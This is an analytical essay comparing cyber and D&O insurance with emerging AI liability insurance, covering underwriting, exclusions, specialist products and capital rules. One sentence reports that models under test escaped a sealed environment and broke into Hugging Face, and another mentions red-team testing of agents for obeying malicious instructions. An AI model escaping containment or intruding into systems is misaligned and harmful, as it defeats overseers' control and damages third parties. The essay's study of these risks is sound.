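In 2021 and 2022, companies without multi-factor authentication had trouble getting insured, which supports Trout's first point. The available evidence is too weak to support Schwarcz and Wolff's claim that cyber insurers were largely ineffective at reducing their customers' exposure, because nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded without insurers' security requirements. For the same reason, Trout cannot show that the requirements reduced harm. The Geneva Association (2026), a think tank funded by insurers, still calls cyber insurance an "under-realised" way to improve security.

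The point about crude prices is weaker. Suppose the refund company already earns $20 million a year from ordinary software, and its insurer bases the premium on total revenue. Launching the refund agent would barely change the premium until the agent earned substantial revenue, even if it immediately exposed the company to a $4 million loss. The premium would restrain the company's use of the agent only if the insurer priced the agent's risk directly, for example by the amount of money it handles.

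Competition also weakens this restraint by lowering premiums. If insuring the agent cost $120,000 a year, the company wouldn't launch it for an annual profit of less than that before insurance. If prices fell by 43%, the premium would be $68,400, and the company might launch an equally dangerous agent for a much smaller profit.

AI insurers have an advantage that early cyber insurers lacked. Trout and colleagues propose using AI systems' performance test results as a partial substitute for claims data, much as cyber insurers can hire testers to try to break into a customer's network. An insurer could send an AI refund agent thousands of fraudulent requests before offering a price. The test would be cheap to repeat after each new version, so insurers might keep using it in a soft market, as they seem to have done with external scans.

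They also acknowledge that AI is changing too fast for insurers' usual approach of offering a little cover and expanding it as claims data accumulate. They say the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. If so, a fixed list of safeguards would probably go out of date even sooner than the cyber insurers' list did.

Schwarcz and Wolff's most persuasive point is that cyber insurers failed to foresee ransomware and imposed strict requirements only after losing money on it. Waiting for losses may be tolerable with refund agents, whose failures are fairly small and should let insurers learn quickly, but it would be a bad way to learn about an AI system that could cause a catastrophe.

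Both sides want companies to report more incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff praise a 2025 California law that makes large AI developers report on their risks and safeguards, and they think earlier mandatory reporting would have improved cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents. These reports would help insurers choose better safeguards, but to win a customer, an insurer could still decide not to ask for those safeguards.

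## Did directors' and officers' insurers police corporate conduct?

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays for lawsuits against the people who run a company. D&O insurers can question a customer's managers in person and see confidential documents, so they often know much more about their customers than cyber insurers do. Yet they have almost never made a customer change its behaviour.

### What the insurance pays for

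For a company listed on a stock exchange, the main risk is a lawsuit by its own shareholders. Typically, the company publishes misleading figures, the truth comes out, the share price falls, and investors who bought at the higher price sue. Baker and Griffith (2007), in *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, put an American public company's chance of facing a shareholder class action at about 2% a year. The median settlement in 2005 was $7 million, but a few very large settlements raised the average to more than $24 million.

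A typical policy has three parts. Side A pays directors and officers directly when the company cannot cover their costs, for example because it is insolvent. Side B reimburses the company when it does cover them. Side C pays the company's own costs when shareholders sue it along with its directors and officers. Only Side A protects the directors' and officers' personal money. Policies exclude fraud, but customers try to limit this exclusion to fraud established by a final court ruling, and nearly all cases settle before a court rules.

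A large company usually can't buy all its D&O cover from one insurer. In late 2005, few insurers would sell a policy with a limit above $25 million, and most limits were $10 million or less. Brokers therefore stack layers of cover into a "tower", with a primary insurer at the bottom and excess insurers above it.

| Company's stock market value | Average D&O cover in 2005 | Policies needed at $10 million each |
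|---|---|---|
| $400 million to $1 billion | $28 million | 3 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $64 million | 7 |
| More than $10 billion | $158 million | 16 |

Excess insurers usually adopt the primary insurer's wording and see its price before they give their own.

### What underwriters looked for

Between late 2004 and early 2006, Baker and Griffith interviewed 41 people who worked with D&O insurance. They spoke to 21 underwriters from 14 companies, as well as actuaries, brokers, lawyers, claims specialists and the managers who buy insurance for large companies. They found interviewees through personal recommendations, so the sample was not random. A hard market was just ending, so insurers were probably stricter than usual. But buyers and brokers, who had less reason to flatter the underwriters, mostly gave the same account.

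The underwriters studied a company's finances and then questioned its senior managers, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Since 1996, one insurer had kept a database of directors whom shareholders had sued. Underwriters cared about formal arrangements, such as how many directors were independent, but more about what they called culture and character. They wanted to know whether bad news reached the top, and whether sales staff could inflate their figures to earn a bonus. When one underwriter asked a chief financial officer whether the company had ever polluted an aquifer, the officer replied that "it was a small aquifer". The underwriter took this as a sign that the officer would explain problems away.

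Underwriters started with a price from a formula based mainly on the company's stock market value, industry and share price volatility, then applied discounts and surcharges. One broker thought an underwriter could adjust the price by about 40% in either direction. At one insurer, a very poor governance score added 10% to 20% to the price. The insurers' own actuaries doubted that underwriters made these adjustments consistently.

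Competition also limited the adjustments. Underwriters knew what a company had paid before, and brokers sometimes told them what rivals were quoting. One underwriter complained that whoever "asks the hard question" goes to the back of the line. In the previous soft market, if only one insurer asked a question, another would sell the policy without an answer.

### Did prices follow risk?

US companies do not have to disclose their D&O premiums, so researchers have had to use Canadian data, surveys or private records. In a 2000 study of Canadian companies, John Core found a significant link between premiums and the quality of governance. Where the premium implied weak governance, the chief executive also tended to be overpaid.

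A later study, *On Lawsuits, Corporate Governance, and Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance*, found higher premiums for larger companies, companies with larger boards, and companies with fewer opportunities to grow. The last finding is surprising because the underwriters told Baker and Griffith that they distrusted fast growth. Interviews with underwriters may be an imperfect guide to the premiums they charge.

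Insurers seem to learn from lawsuits. *Changing Guards* (Verstein 2022) cites a study by Dain Donelson and Christopher Yust in which premiums rose significantly when a shareholder lawsuit settled, but not when a court dismissed it.

It is less clear that good governance prevents lawsuits. Baker and Griffith cite one study of 1988 to 2000 in which companies with more independent boards were less likely to be sued, and another in which several measures of governance, including board independence, did not help predict lawsuits. Executive pay may be a better predictor. Eric Talley and Gudrun Johnsen estimated that each 1% increase in the share of a chief executive's contract devoted to medium- and long-term incentives raised expected litigation by 0.3% and expected settlement costs by $3.4 million. The underwriters who studied pay were therefore probably looking at something relevant to the risk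 of lawsuits.

Verstein cites studies in which companies with more D&O insurance made acquisitions that investors received less well, and had to correct their accounts more often. This could be moral hazard, but managers who expect trouble might also buy more insurance. A study of Chinese companies, however, found that D&O insurance improved governance.

Baker and Griffith collected their research in a 2010 book, *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct*. *Failed Governance* (2018), an essay about the book, takes the research to show that D&O premiums do not really vary with risk. That claim goes further than the evidence above. Premiums do seem to vary with risk, but perhaps by too little to change how anyone runs a company. An insurer can also rank its customers correctly by risk and still charge all of them too little.

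### Knowing the risk without reducing it

*The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (Baker and Griffith, 2007) reports that D&O insurers did not monitor companies during the policy period or control the cost of defending lawsuits. Insurers sometimes sent out booklets or gave advice, but they did not require customers to follow it to renew their policies. According to Verstein, the research hinted at only one case in which an insurer insisted on a change because of worries about governance.

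In 2021, cyber insurers knew little about each customer's security but refused to cover companies without multi-factor authentication. D&O insurers, by contrast, investigated each customer in detail and adjusted the price, but did not make the company change its conduct. An insurer can therefore be fairly good at pricing risk without enforcing any standard. The price might still encourage better conduct, but only if the difference in price is large enough for the people in charge to care about.

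### Was competition to blame?

Kevin LaCroix once ran a D&O insurance business founded on the idea that offering help with avoiding lawsuits would attract customers, but it failed. In The D&O Diary's *Why Aren't D&O Insurers Better Corporate Governance Monitors* (2006), LaCroix explains that customers will not use such services if even one competitor offers similar cover at a similar price without the extra work. The business also could not reward customers with lower prices, because some rival would always match or beat the discount without asking them to do anything.

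Verstein instead blames too little competition. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of costing its insurer $20 million. An insurer that investigates would charge $1 million a year. An insurer that doesn't investigate might charge $600,000, which is the right price for a typical company, whose chance is 3%. If a claim came in the first year, the second insurer could then charge $1.02 million a year for the next 20 years. Either insurer would collect $21 million over the 21 years, but the second would never check anything. The second approach works only if the customer stays, and figures from the broker Aon show that 93% to 96% of D&O customers stayed with their insurer each year between 2012 and 2018.

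Verstein proposes requiring companies to change insurers at least every five years. Insurers could then no longer rely on recovering their losses later and would have to look for trouble in advance.

Competition could still be strong despite the high renewal rate, because insurers may give in to companies that can credibly threaten to leave. Baker and Griffith describe the market as fluid and easy to enter. Verstein's claim that insurers stop investigating after the first year looks too strong. An insurance buyer in the 2007 study said that renewal paperwork had once taken half an hour and now took about a week.

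Competition also can't fully explain why D&O insurers did limited policing. Verstein describes an insurer that offered in 2003 to review companies' governance in return for possibly better terms or prices. Clients and brokers were extremely reluctant, even though the market was hard that year and customers should have found it difficult to switch insurers. Cyber insurers used their hard market to impose security controls, while D&O insurers used theirs mainly to charge more and ask more questions.

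### Other reasons why insurers did so little

The managers who choose the insurer are spending the shareholders' money, and Baker and Griffith conclude that this conflict of interest is at least partly responsible for the lack of monitoring. A strict insurer might save the company money, but the managers would have to put up with its questions and might gain little from the saving. They may also have left by the time a lax insurer raises its price. Shareholders can't easily object, because they don't see the premium.

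This weakens the case for competition between insurers, because a strict insurer that saves a company money will win its business only if the managers choosing the policy care about the saving. Mandatory rotation would not solve this, since the same managers would choose the next insurer.

Another reason is that many companies did not want the advice, even for free. LaCroix found that some suspected their insurer of looking for an excuse to refuse a claim. Some of the companies' lawyers encouraged this suspicion or wanted to sell the same advice themselves. Good advisers were also expensive, and senior managers at insurance companies saw little reason to pay for them.

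The advice might not have worked anyway. LaCroix points out that a sprinkler has an obvious benefit, whereas a well-run company can still be sued when its whole industry slumps. Baker and Griffith add that what an insurer learns about avoiding lawsuits at one company may be useless at the next, so it may never recover the cost of learning it. Verstein doubts that monitoring is so difficult, because insurers already know how to spot problems at new customers and supervise much stranger risks. For example, insurance for *Cold Mountain* required Nicole Kidman to wear a support bandage on her knee and let a double do anything that might strain it.

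The tower also divides the benefits of monitoring. Suppose a company has a 4% chance each year of a lawsuit that would cost its insurers $24 million, and that a yearly review costing $150,000 would reduce the chance to 3%. If each policy has a limit of $10 million, the expected savings are:

| Layer | Share of a $24 million loss | Yearly saving from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurer | $10 million | $100,000 |
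| First excess insurer | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Second excess insurer | $4 million | $40,000 |
| Any higher layers | Nothing | Nothing |

The review is worth $240,000 in total, but the primary insurer would lose $50,000 a year by paying for it alone. If all three insurers shared the cost, each could gain. But they would have to agree on the review, and the company would have to accept it.

These explanations are compatible. Competition was probably enough to defeat an insurer that tried to be strict in a soft market. But insurers didn't impose conditions in a hard market either, and two other factors better explain that: the managers' own interests, and the lack of a simple precaution that clearly prevents shareholder lawsuits. Managers couldn't leave a monopoly insurer for a competitor, but the insurer would still have to know which precautions to require.

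LaCroix doubts that the lack of supervision by insurers does much harm, because managers worry more about regulators, prosecutors and disgrace than about costs an insurer would pay. If so, D&O insurance causes little moral hazard, but stricter insurers would also have little influence on managers.

### Prices since 2001

D&O insurance has swung between hard and soft markets like other kinds of liability insurance. Advisen's *D&O Insurance Market Insight* (2005) reports that the average premium rose sharply in 2001 and 2002, peaked at the beginning of 2004 and then fell for the rest of that year. Meanwhile, new shareholder class actions increased by 17% and settlements grew much larger.

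Insurers asked for less information as prices fell. A broker told Baker and Griffith that it had become easier to find an insurer that didn't require a "warranty", a statement of whether the company knows of anything likely to lead to a claim. Some insurers had also begun to sell Side A cover that they could not cancel retroactively, even if the application contained false answers.

By 2019 prices were rising again. Figures from the broker Woodruff Sawyer, which Verstein cites, show that only 1% of customers got a lower price that year and 38% paid the same, so most of the rest presumably paid more. The trade magazine Leader's Edge (2025) dates the hard market to 2020 to 2022. Prices then fell quickly. In May, Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the first-quarter drop was a record for the decade.

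The soft market was continuing in October 2025, according to Leader's Edge. In March 2025, AM Best had warned that premiums might have fallen "too far, too quickly". A broker and an insurance executive told the magazine that prices could rise suddenly, as they had in 2001 and 2020, and leave some companies without cover.

People in the industry largely attribute the price cuts to new insurers. In Lowenstein Sandler's *New Year, New D&O Insurance Trends*, a discussion published by an American law firm, Matthew Kerman says a lot of new capacity had entered the market over the previous two to three years, and many clients were paying less as a result. An earlier discussion, Lowenstein Sandler's *An Update From the Front Lines*, describes many new entrants and especially strong competition for excess layers. New insurers can start selling excess layers fairly easily because they can copy the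 primary insurer's wording and rely on that insurer's investigation. These accounts are plausible, but they do not show how far prices would have fallen without the new insurers.

Competition has had a mixed effect on policy terms. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Brokers Should Rethink D&O Priorities* advises brokers to use the competition to get wider cover instead of the lowest price. But it warns of new exclusions, including one for claims about mishandled fingerprint and facial recognition data. There is little sign that insurers dropped demands for better conduct, probably because they had made few.

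### How AI liability differs

An AI insurer should find it easier than a D&O insurer to know which safeguards to ask for. It can test an AI agent that issues refunds with and without human approval, but nobody can test a chief executive's honesty this way. The results may also apply to other customers that use the same model. AI safeguards are less proven than sprinklers, but an insurer can measure the direct effect of some of them.

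The buyer may also have better incentives if it is a small AI company, because the founders often own much of the company and so keep much of any saving on insurance. But a large listed developer has the same conflict between managers and shareholders as any other listed company, and its managers may be just as reluctant to let an insurer question their decisions.

The victims also differ. In a shareholder lawsuit, the people claiming losses are investors in the company that bought the insurance, whereas AI failures can hurt people who have no connection with the developer and no say in how it is run.

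Climate change is a recent exception, and it suggests when D&O insurers might take more interest in their customers' conduct. For *D&O Insurers as Climate Governance Monitors*, Miazad (2024) interviewed people in the industry and found that some insurers had begun to monitor how boards deal with climate change. The broker Marsh had also enlisted law firms to help insurers assess these risks. Miazad argues that insurers have an unusually strong reason to act on climate change because it threatens their investments and many of their other policies as well as their D&O business. The practice is still new, and interviews can't show whether it has changed what companies do.

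Insurers could have a similar reason to check the developer of a widely used AI model, because the model's failure could lead to claims under several kinds of policy at once. An insurer that sells all of them could gain far more from checking the developer than it would save on the developer's own policy. But the developer could still buy that policy from an insurer with less exposure to the other claims.

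## What does AI insurance demand today, and are insurers undercutting each other?

In 2026 most insured AI losses fall under policies that don't mention AI. Suppose the refund company bought technology errors-and-omissions insurance before it built its agent. The policy has no clause about AI, so it would probably cover the agent too, even though the insurer asks nothing about the agent and charges nothing extra for it. This is called silent cover. Affirmative AI cover is insurance that expressly includes AI losses.

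Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent, most of it in cyber, D&O, general liability and technology errors-and-omissions policies. The figure can only be a rough estimate because, according to the same report, many insurers probably don't know how exposed they are.

The percentage is a share of what insurers cover, so it could fall without anyone gaining cover. Suppose silent policies cover $90 of possible losses for every $10 that affirmative policies cover. If new exclusions removed $50 of the silent cover, the silent share would fall from 90% to 80%, but total cover would halve.

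### What underwriters know about their customers' AI

In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed 144 people who work there. CSIS reports that 86% of underwriters expected their customers to use more AI over the next two to three years. But the association warned that most answers reflected opinion rather than data. Insurers collected little information about AI when they sold policies and could not always tell whether a customer used it.

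Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues contrast this with a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. But the two surveys covered different things, and a company that uses only a simple chatbot may manage it adequately without such a system. The underwriters may also have picked safer customers than average, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

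The wording of a silent policy may not fit AI either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CSIS, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised them to check how their insurance policies define a "user". If the definition covers only employees and contractors, the policy might not cover what a rogue agent does, and a company with silent cover may not find out until it makes a claim.

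Silent cover can also become more underpriced over time even if no insurer cuts its price. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, compiled an index of publicly known AI incidents and another of AI use. Incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, even though incidents per use fell, because use grew by about 350% a year. If the refund agent's expected claims likewise doubled from $75,000 to $150,000, a premium based on the company's size might hardly change. Trout and colleagues admit that the indexes' data are too noisy for strong conclusions, but they sensibly suggest basing premiums partly on how much a customer uses AI.

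### The new exclusions

Insurers have responded mainly by excluding AI from coverage. The Insurance Services Office writes standard wording that many American insurers use, and its generative AI exclusion for general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers, including Chubb, Travelers, AIG and W. R. Berkley, filed for AI exclusions in 2026. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

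An insurer that files an AI exclusion can use it but may never do so. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Nobody seems to have counted how many policies now contain an AI exclusion.

Some exclusions are worded very broadly. Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose an employee of the refund company sends a large refund by mistake, and the shop's lawsuit wrongly blames the agent. The insurer could then refuse to pay for an ordinary human error.

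Other insurers still cover AI losses, but only up to a sublimit. If the refund company's $5 million policy paid at most $500,000 for AI losses, the agent would cost the insurer only about $10,000 a year in expected claims. An insurer with so little at stake would not pay for much testing.

Insurers have reason to be nervous about AI. CSIS cites an estimate that people filed about 800 consumer lawsuits over AI against American businesses in 2025, 140% more than the year before. It also argues that insurers can't estimate an average AI loss, because known cases range from 812 Canadian dollars for an airline chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But the cases on CSIS's list have little in common (another is a fraud in which criminals faked a company's executives on video), and an insurer could price chatbot mistakes without knowing what a copyright case costs.

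CSIS also reproduces a Geneva Association table showing whether eight kinds of business insurance cover 14 kinds of AI risk. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are excluded, 9 have limited cover and 13 have cover available. CSIS treats the table as showing the industry's retreat, but it is weak evidence of how much cover businesses have lost, because most policies were never meant to cover most risks. Even if each risk had full cover under exactly one kind of policy, 98 combinations would still be excluded.

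### What the specialists sell

A small market for affirmative cover has grown up alongside the exclusions.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than agreed | Customer and insurer set a target accuracy or error rate in advance |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false or inaccurate output, breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
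| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | For medium-sized and large companies |
| AXA XL | Tampering with training data, misuse of others' content, breaches of the EU's AI Act | An addition to cyber insurance, for companies with their own generative AI models |
| CFC | AI losses under seven existing kinds of policy | Express wording added in June 2026 |

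HSB, an American insurer owned by Munich Re, sells AI liability cover to small businesses, and the state-controlled People's Insurance Company of China has tried out policies for generative AI.

Munich Re, which has sold its aiSure product since 2018, is the clearest case of an insurer that tests what it covers. In one deal described by CSIS, it insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. The payout depends on the same metric that Munich Re tested beforehand. Nobody has to prove negligence, so the insurer gains little by hiring lawyers to keep a failure quiet. But a single metric may miss the important failures. For example, a refund agent could answer 99.9% of emails correctly and still pay $4 million to fraudsters.

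Armilla is a managing general agent, so the insurers that back it, Chaucer and Axis Capital at Lloyd's, carry the risk. As with any such agent, its incentive to test customers carefully depends on how much of its pay is tied to the eventual claims.

Testudo launched its product in January 2026 with the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its policies pay for claims made against a customer during the policy year. The insurer therefore doesn't have to wait many years to see whether new lawsuits will arise under an old policy, so it should notice sooner if it is charging too little.

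AXA XL's cover excludes companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that insurers can more easily check customers that control their own model. The businesses that know least about the AI they use are therefore the hardest to insure. Beazley instead requires customers to answer structured questions about how they govern AI before it will cover them. This is cheaper than testing but relies on honest answers.

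Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat performance tests during the policy year, and eventually to get usage data directly from cloud companies and AI developers. Few insurers seem to do anything like this yet.

Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying AI model, since one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. This exclusion protects the insurer but removes much of its reason to care which model a customer uses. It could also lead to disputes. If fraudsters trick the refund agent, the company may blame the model while the model's developer blames the company's design. Without detailed logs, an insurer could not tell who was right.

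The highest limits are large enough for most everyday failures, including the refund company's $4 million loss, but they are less suitable for the developer whose system could cause $100 million of harm. The strict insurer could win that developer's business only at limits above roughly $27 million to $43 million. Armilla's maximum is below that range and AIUC's is above it, but many customers presumably buy less than the maximum.

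### A standard written by an insurance seller

AIUC also wrote a safety standard for AI agents, called AIUC-1. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Before a company gets a certificate, an outside auditor checks its controls, and testers attack its agent to find out, for example, whether it leaks private data or obeys malicious instructions. The certificate lasts a year, but the company must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it. AIUC uses the results to decide whether to insure the agent and at what price. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, is one of AIUC's policyholders.

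This is much more demanding than a yearly questionnaire. If the refund company removed human approval in March, a test in April might reveal the change, instead of an adjuster discovering it after the fraud.

But AIUC has a conflict of interest. It wants the standard to be strict enough to prevent claims but easy enough that many companies pass and buy insurance. Sales bring in money immediately, while claims may come years later, and other insurers may pay most of them.

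Trout and colleagues argue that an insurer is a better judge of safety than a firm that only sells audits, because the insurer pays when it is wrong. By one estimate, more than 500 firms in Britain offer to check AI systems, and few if any are certified by the national accreditation body. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Munich Re has a clearer incentive when it tests a system and pays for the system's failures with its own money. Using an outside auditor helps only partly, since companies usually choose and pay their own auditors and may prefer a lenient one.

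The standard could also go wrong by protecting companies in court without making their agents safer. Trout and colleagues list legal protection as one of three purposes of standards, because a court may accept a recognised standard as proof of reasonable care. They see this as a benefit because it makes lawsuits more predictable, but it might also lead an insurer to favour the symbolic safeguards that Schwarcz and Wolff worry about. The best protection against this would be published evidence that certified agents cause fewer losses, but none exists yet.

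Much of the favourable research on AI insurance comes from AIUC staff, including Trout. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has three coauthors from AIUC and others from universities, insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The report therefore had plenty of informed readers, but under its disclaimer, being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim.

AIUC's report claims that about $200 billion of future American economic output depends on insurers doing their part. To get this number, AIUC took an International Monetary Fund forecast of how much AI will raise output over ten years. It then lowered and raised the country's AI readiness score slightly and scaled the forecast in proportion. The two results differed by $205 billion. AIUC chose the size of these changes itself and did not measure whether insurance would cause them, so the result is closer to an assumption than a finding.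 The report's criticisms of the industry are more persuasive, because AIUC has less to gain from telling potential partners that they compete in harmful ways.

### Cover for the largest developers

The companies that build the most advanced models have very little insurance for their size. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers did not have enough capacity for such companies. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was five times as large as OpenAI's reported cover.

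Anthropic discussed the limits of its insurance in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, which it filed to sell shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026) quotes the filing as stating that current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

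The warning matches what Kalinich said from the insurers' side, but it doesn't show that Anthropic tried and failed to buy more cover. Companies list many possible risks in these filings, partly so that investors can't later accuse them of hiding something.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay for someone else's losses. CSIS says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all promise to cover customers who face intellectual property claims, and Anthropic's uncapped indemnities may include these promises. They are hard to insure because thousands of customers could make claims at once. Sellers adds that insurance did not fully cover the copyright settlement.

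For most other harms, developers pass the risk on to their customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous twelve months, and CSIS says other developers' terms are similar. If the refund company paid $200,000 a year for the model behind its agent, it could recover at most $200,000 of a $4 million loss from the developer. The company's own insurer would have to push for safer models by influencing which one the company buys. That pressure is probably weak, because there are only a handful of developers to choose from.

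Sellers also reports that the filing discloses rising D&O costs. This is unsurprising, since a listed company can face class actions from its new shareholders. But D&O insurers have rarely made customers change their conduct, and they care mainly about losses to investors. A higher D&O premium is therefore unlikely to make Anthropic's models much safer.

Insurers have little power over a company as large as Anthropic. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at about $16.3 billion. A policy as large as OpenAI's would equal little more than three days of that revenue, so Anthropic could easily do without it. Developers can also insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own.

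In June 2026 Gallagher Re concluded that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models because developers restricted access to some of them and most public tests had become too easy. It said insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

### Is there a price war?

There is no good evidence that sellers of affirmative AI cover are undercutting each other. Nobody seems to have published a record of their prices like the ones brokers keep for cyber insurance. There are no known cases of a seller dropping a safety condition to win a customer, or of a company shopping around for an easy audit. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that sellers are keeping up their prices and standards, because the products are new and sellers have no reason to publicize cases like these.

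CFC may have added AI to seven kinds of policy to win customers with wider cover. But if those policies already covered AI without naming it, CFC only made its existing promise clearer. Beazley's questions, by contrast, suggest more scrutiny.

CSIS reports that premiums for technology insurance in China grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with about 7.4% for insurance generally. Rapid growth can be a sign of underpricing, as it was among American liability insurers in the early 1980s. But the Chinese figure includes many technologies besides AI, and the government promotes this insurance to speed up their adoption, so price cutting is only one possible explanation.

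The specialists may not be competing much yet. Trout and colleagues say the first sellers of a new kind of insurance can earn high profits by covering risks nobody else knows how to price. Schwarcz and Wolff forecast that competition will keep assessments of AI light, but this can't be tested properly until more insurers are competing for the same customers.

Demand may be weaker than the surveys suggest. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for cover that expressly included generative AI. If the refund company's ordinary technology policy cost $120,000, a 10% increase would add $12,000, well short of the $75,000 in claims an insurer should expect from the agent. Customers who expect to pay so little might prefer whichever insurer asks the fewest questions.

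The evidence of competition is better in the older markets that contain most silent AI cover. Cyber and D&O prices have both fallen, and some cyber insurers have shortened their questionnaires. An insurer that charges less for a cyber policy also charges less for any AI losses the policy silently covers. Competition may therefore already be making AI cover cheaper and less strict, even though these insurers are not thinking about AI.

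### Withdrawal or free cover?

CSIS describes the industry as "regulating by withdrawal" because most large insurers are preparing to exclude AI instead of setting conditions for covering it. On this view, the main problem is that companies can't buy enough insurance, and an insurer that refuses to cover AI at any price gives them no reason to adopt safeguards.

But while silent cover lasts, it is a very lax competitor. Suppose the refund company could afford a $4 million loss. Its yearly cost of running the agent would depend heavily on its insurance:

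| Cover for the agent | Yearly cost to the company | Does it pay for human approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent, and certain to pay | $5,000 | No |
| Silent, with a 50% chance of paying | $41,250 | Yes, just |
| Excluded | $60,000 | Yes |
| Affirmative, at a risk-based premium | $82,500 | Yes |

These costs include the $20,000 safeguard if the company buys it, any extra premium for the agent, and the losses the company expects to bear itself. A strict insurer charging $60,000 can't compete with one that covers the agent for nothing. The silent insurer isn't underpricing on purpose, but the effect on the company is the same. If the company thinks its old policy has more than about a 53% chance of paying, it won't buy the safeguard.

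An exclusion gives the company its own reason to pay for human approval again. On average, affirmative cover still costs more than going without, because the premium also covers the insurer's staff and profit. The company would buy it mainly if it disliked risk or its clients insisted.

The poorer company, with only $1 million, would still run the agent without human approval, and the shops would bear most of the loss. Withdrawal is therefore most harmful where the companies using AI are too poor to pay for the damage. CSIS is more worried that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI. Slower adoption would also prevent some accidents, but people would lose whatever good the unused systems would have done.

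Both problems exist at once, because exclusions generally take effect as policies come up for renewal. Lawyers and insurers often compare this to the early years of cyber insurance, when exclusions from ordinary policies made room for a separate product. Going by the figures above, affirmative insurers can't sell much until silent cover disappears. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to become a mainstream product, and many companies might have no cover for AI while AI insurance develops.

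Competition could also slow the change. An insurer that applies its AI exclusion may lose customers to one that leaves it out, particularly in a soft market. AIG got an exclusion approved but has not used it, which fits this explanation, although AIG may simply think its losses are still too small to justify one. If insurers do start competing by leaving out the exclusion, the effect on safety will depend mainly on whether they ask customers about their AI first.

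## Can capital rules, ratings and reinsurers restrain an underpricing insurer?

An insurer that doesn't have enough money to pay a claim in full can charge far too little and still expect to break even. Suppose a new insurer has $10 million of capital, the owners' money that it uses to pay claims once premiums run out. It sells a single $100 million policy to the developer without safeguards, whose chance of failure is 4% a year. If nothing happens, the insurer keeps the premium. If the system fails, the insurer pays out the premium and its $10 million, then closes. The policy's expected loss is $4 million a year, but the owners break even at a premium of about $0.42 million, because a 96% chance of gaining $0.42 million balances a 4% chance of losing $10 million.

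| Insurer's capital | Premium at which its owners break even | Most it could pay after a $100 million failure |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.42 million | $10.4 million |
| $30 million | $1.25 million | $31 million |
| $55 million | $2.3 million | $57 million |
| $96 million or more | $4.0 million | $100 million |

An insurer with less than about $55 million could undercut the strict offer of $2.3 million in this way, and it would have little reason to ask for safeguards. Cutting the chance of failure from 4% to 1% would save the owners of the $10 million insurer only about $0.3 million a year, so their $100 million policy works much like one with a $10 million limit.

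A developer with enough assets to pay for the harm should refuse such a policy, since it would owe whatever the insurer couldn't pay. But a judgment-proof developer that only needs to show its clients it is insured might be happy with it.

The owners also lose future profits if the insurer fails. If they expected those profits to be worth $20 million, they would have $30 million at stake and would need a premium of $1.25 million. Established insurers therefore have more reason to be careful than new insurers or those close to failure.

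### How much capital an insurer must hold

American states used to require every insurer to hold a fixed minimum amount of capital, whatever its size or risks. NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital* explains that state regulators responded to the many insurer failures of the 1980s with a formula that sets a separate minimum for each company. The formula adds up charges for the insurer's main risks, including bad investments and underpriced policies, then reduces the total because these risks are unlikely to all cause losses at once.

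Regulators gain power over an insurer as its capital falls towards a benchmark that the formula produces. The thresholds below come from the NAIC and from *What Is Risk-Based Capital*, a guide for captive insurers.

| Capital as a percentage of the benchmark | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 300% or more | None |
| 200% to 300% | The regulator checks the trend and may step in |
| 150% to 200% | The insurer must submit a plan to correct the problem |
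| 100% to 150% | The regulator takes a more direct part in the plan |
| 70% to 100% | The regulator may take control |
| Below 70% | The regulator must take control |

According to the law firm Locke Lord, states also limit the share of its capital that a licensed insurer can stake on one risk. The limit is commonly 10%, so the insurer with $10 million in capital could keep only $1 million of the developer's risk and would have to reinsure the other $99 million.

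An article of the European Union's Solvency II rules, reproduced in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to absorb its losses over the next year with 99.5% confidence, so that only a one-in-200-year loss should ruin it. An insurer whose only policy was the developer's would need about $100 million, including the premium, and could no longer profit from being unable to pay.

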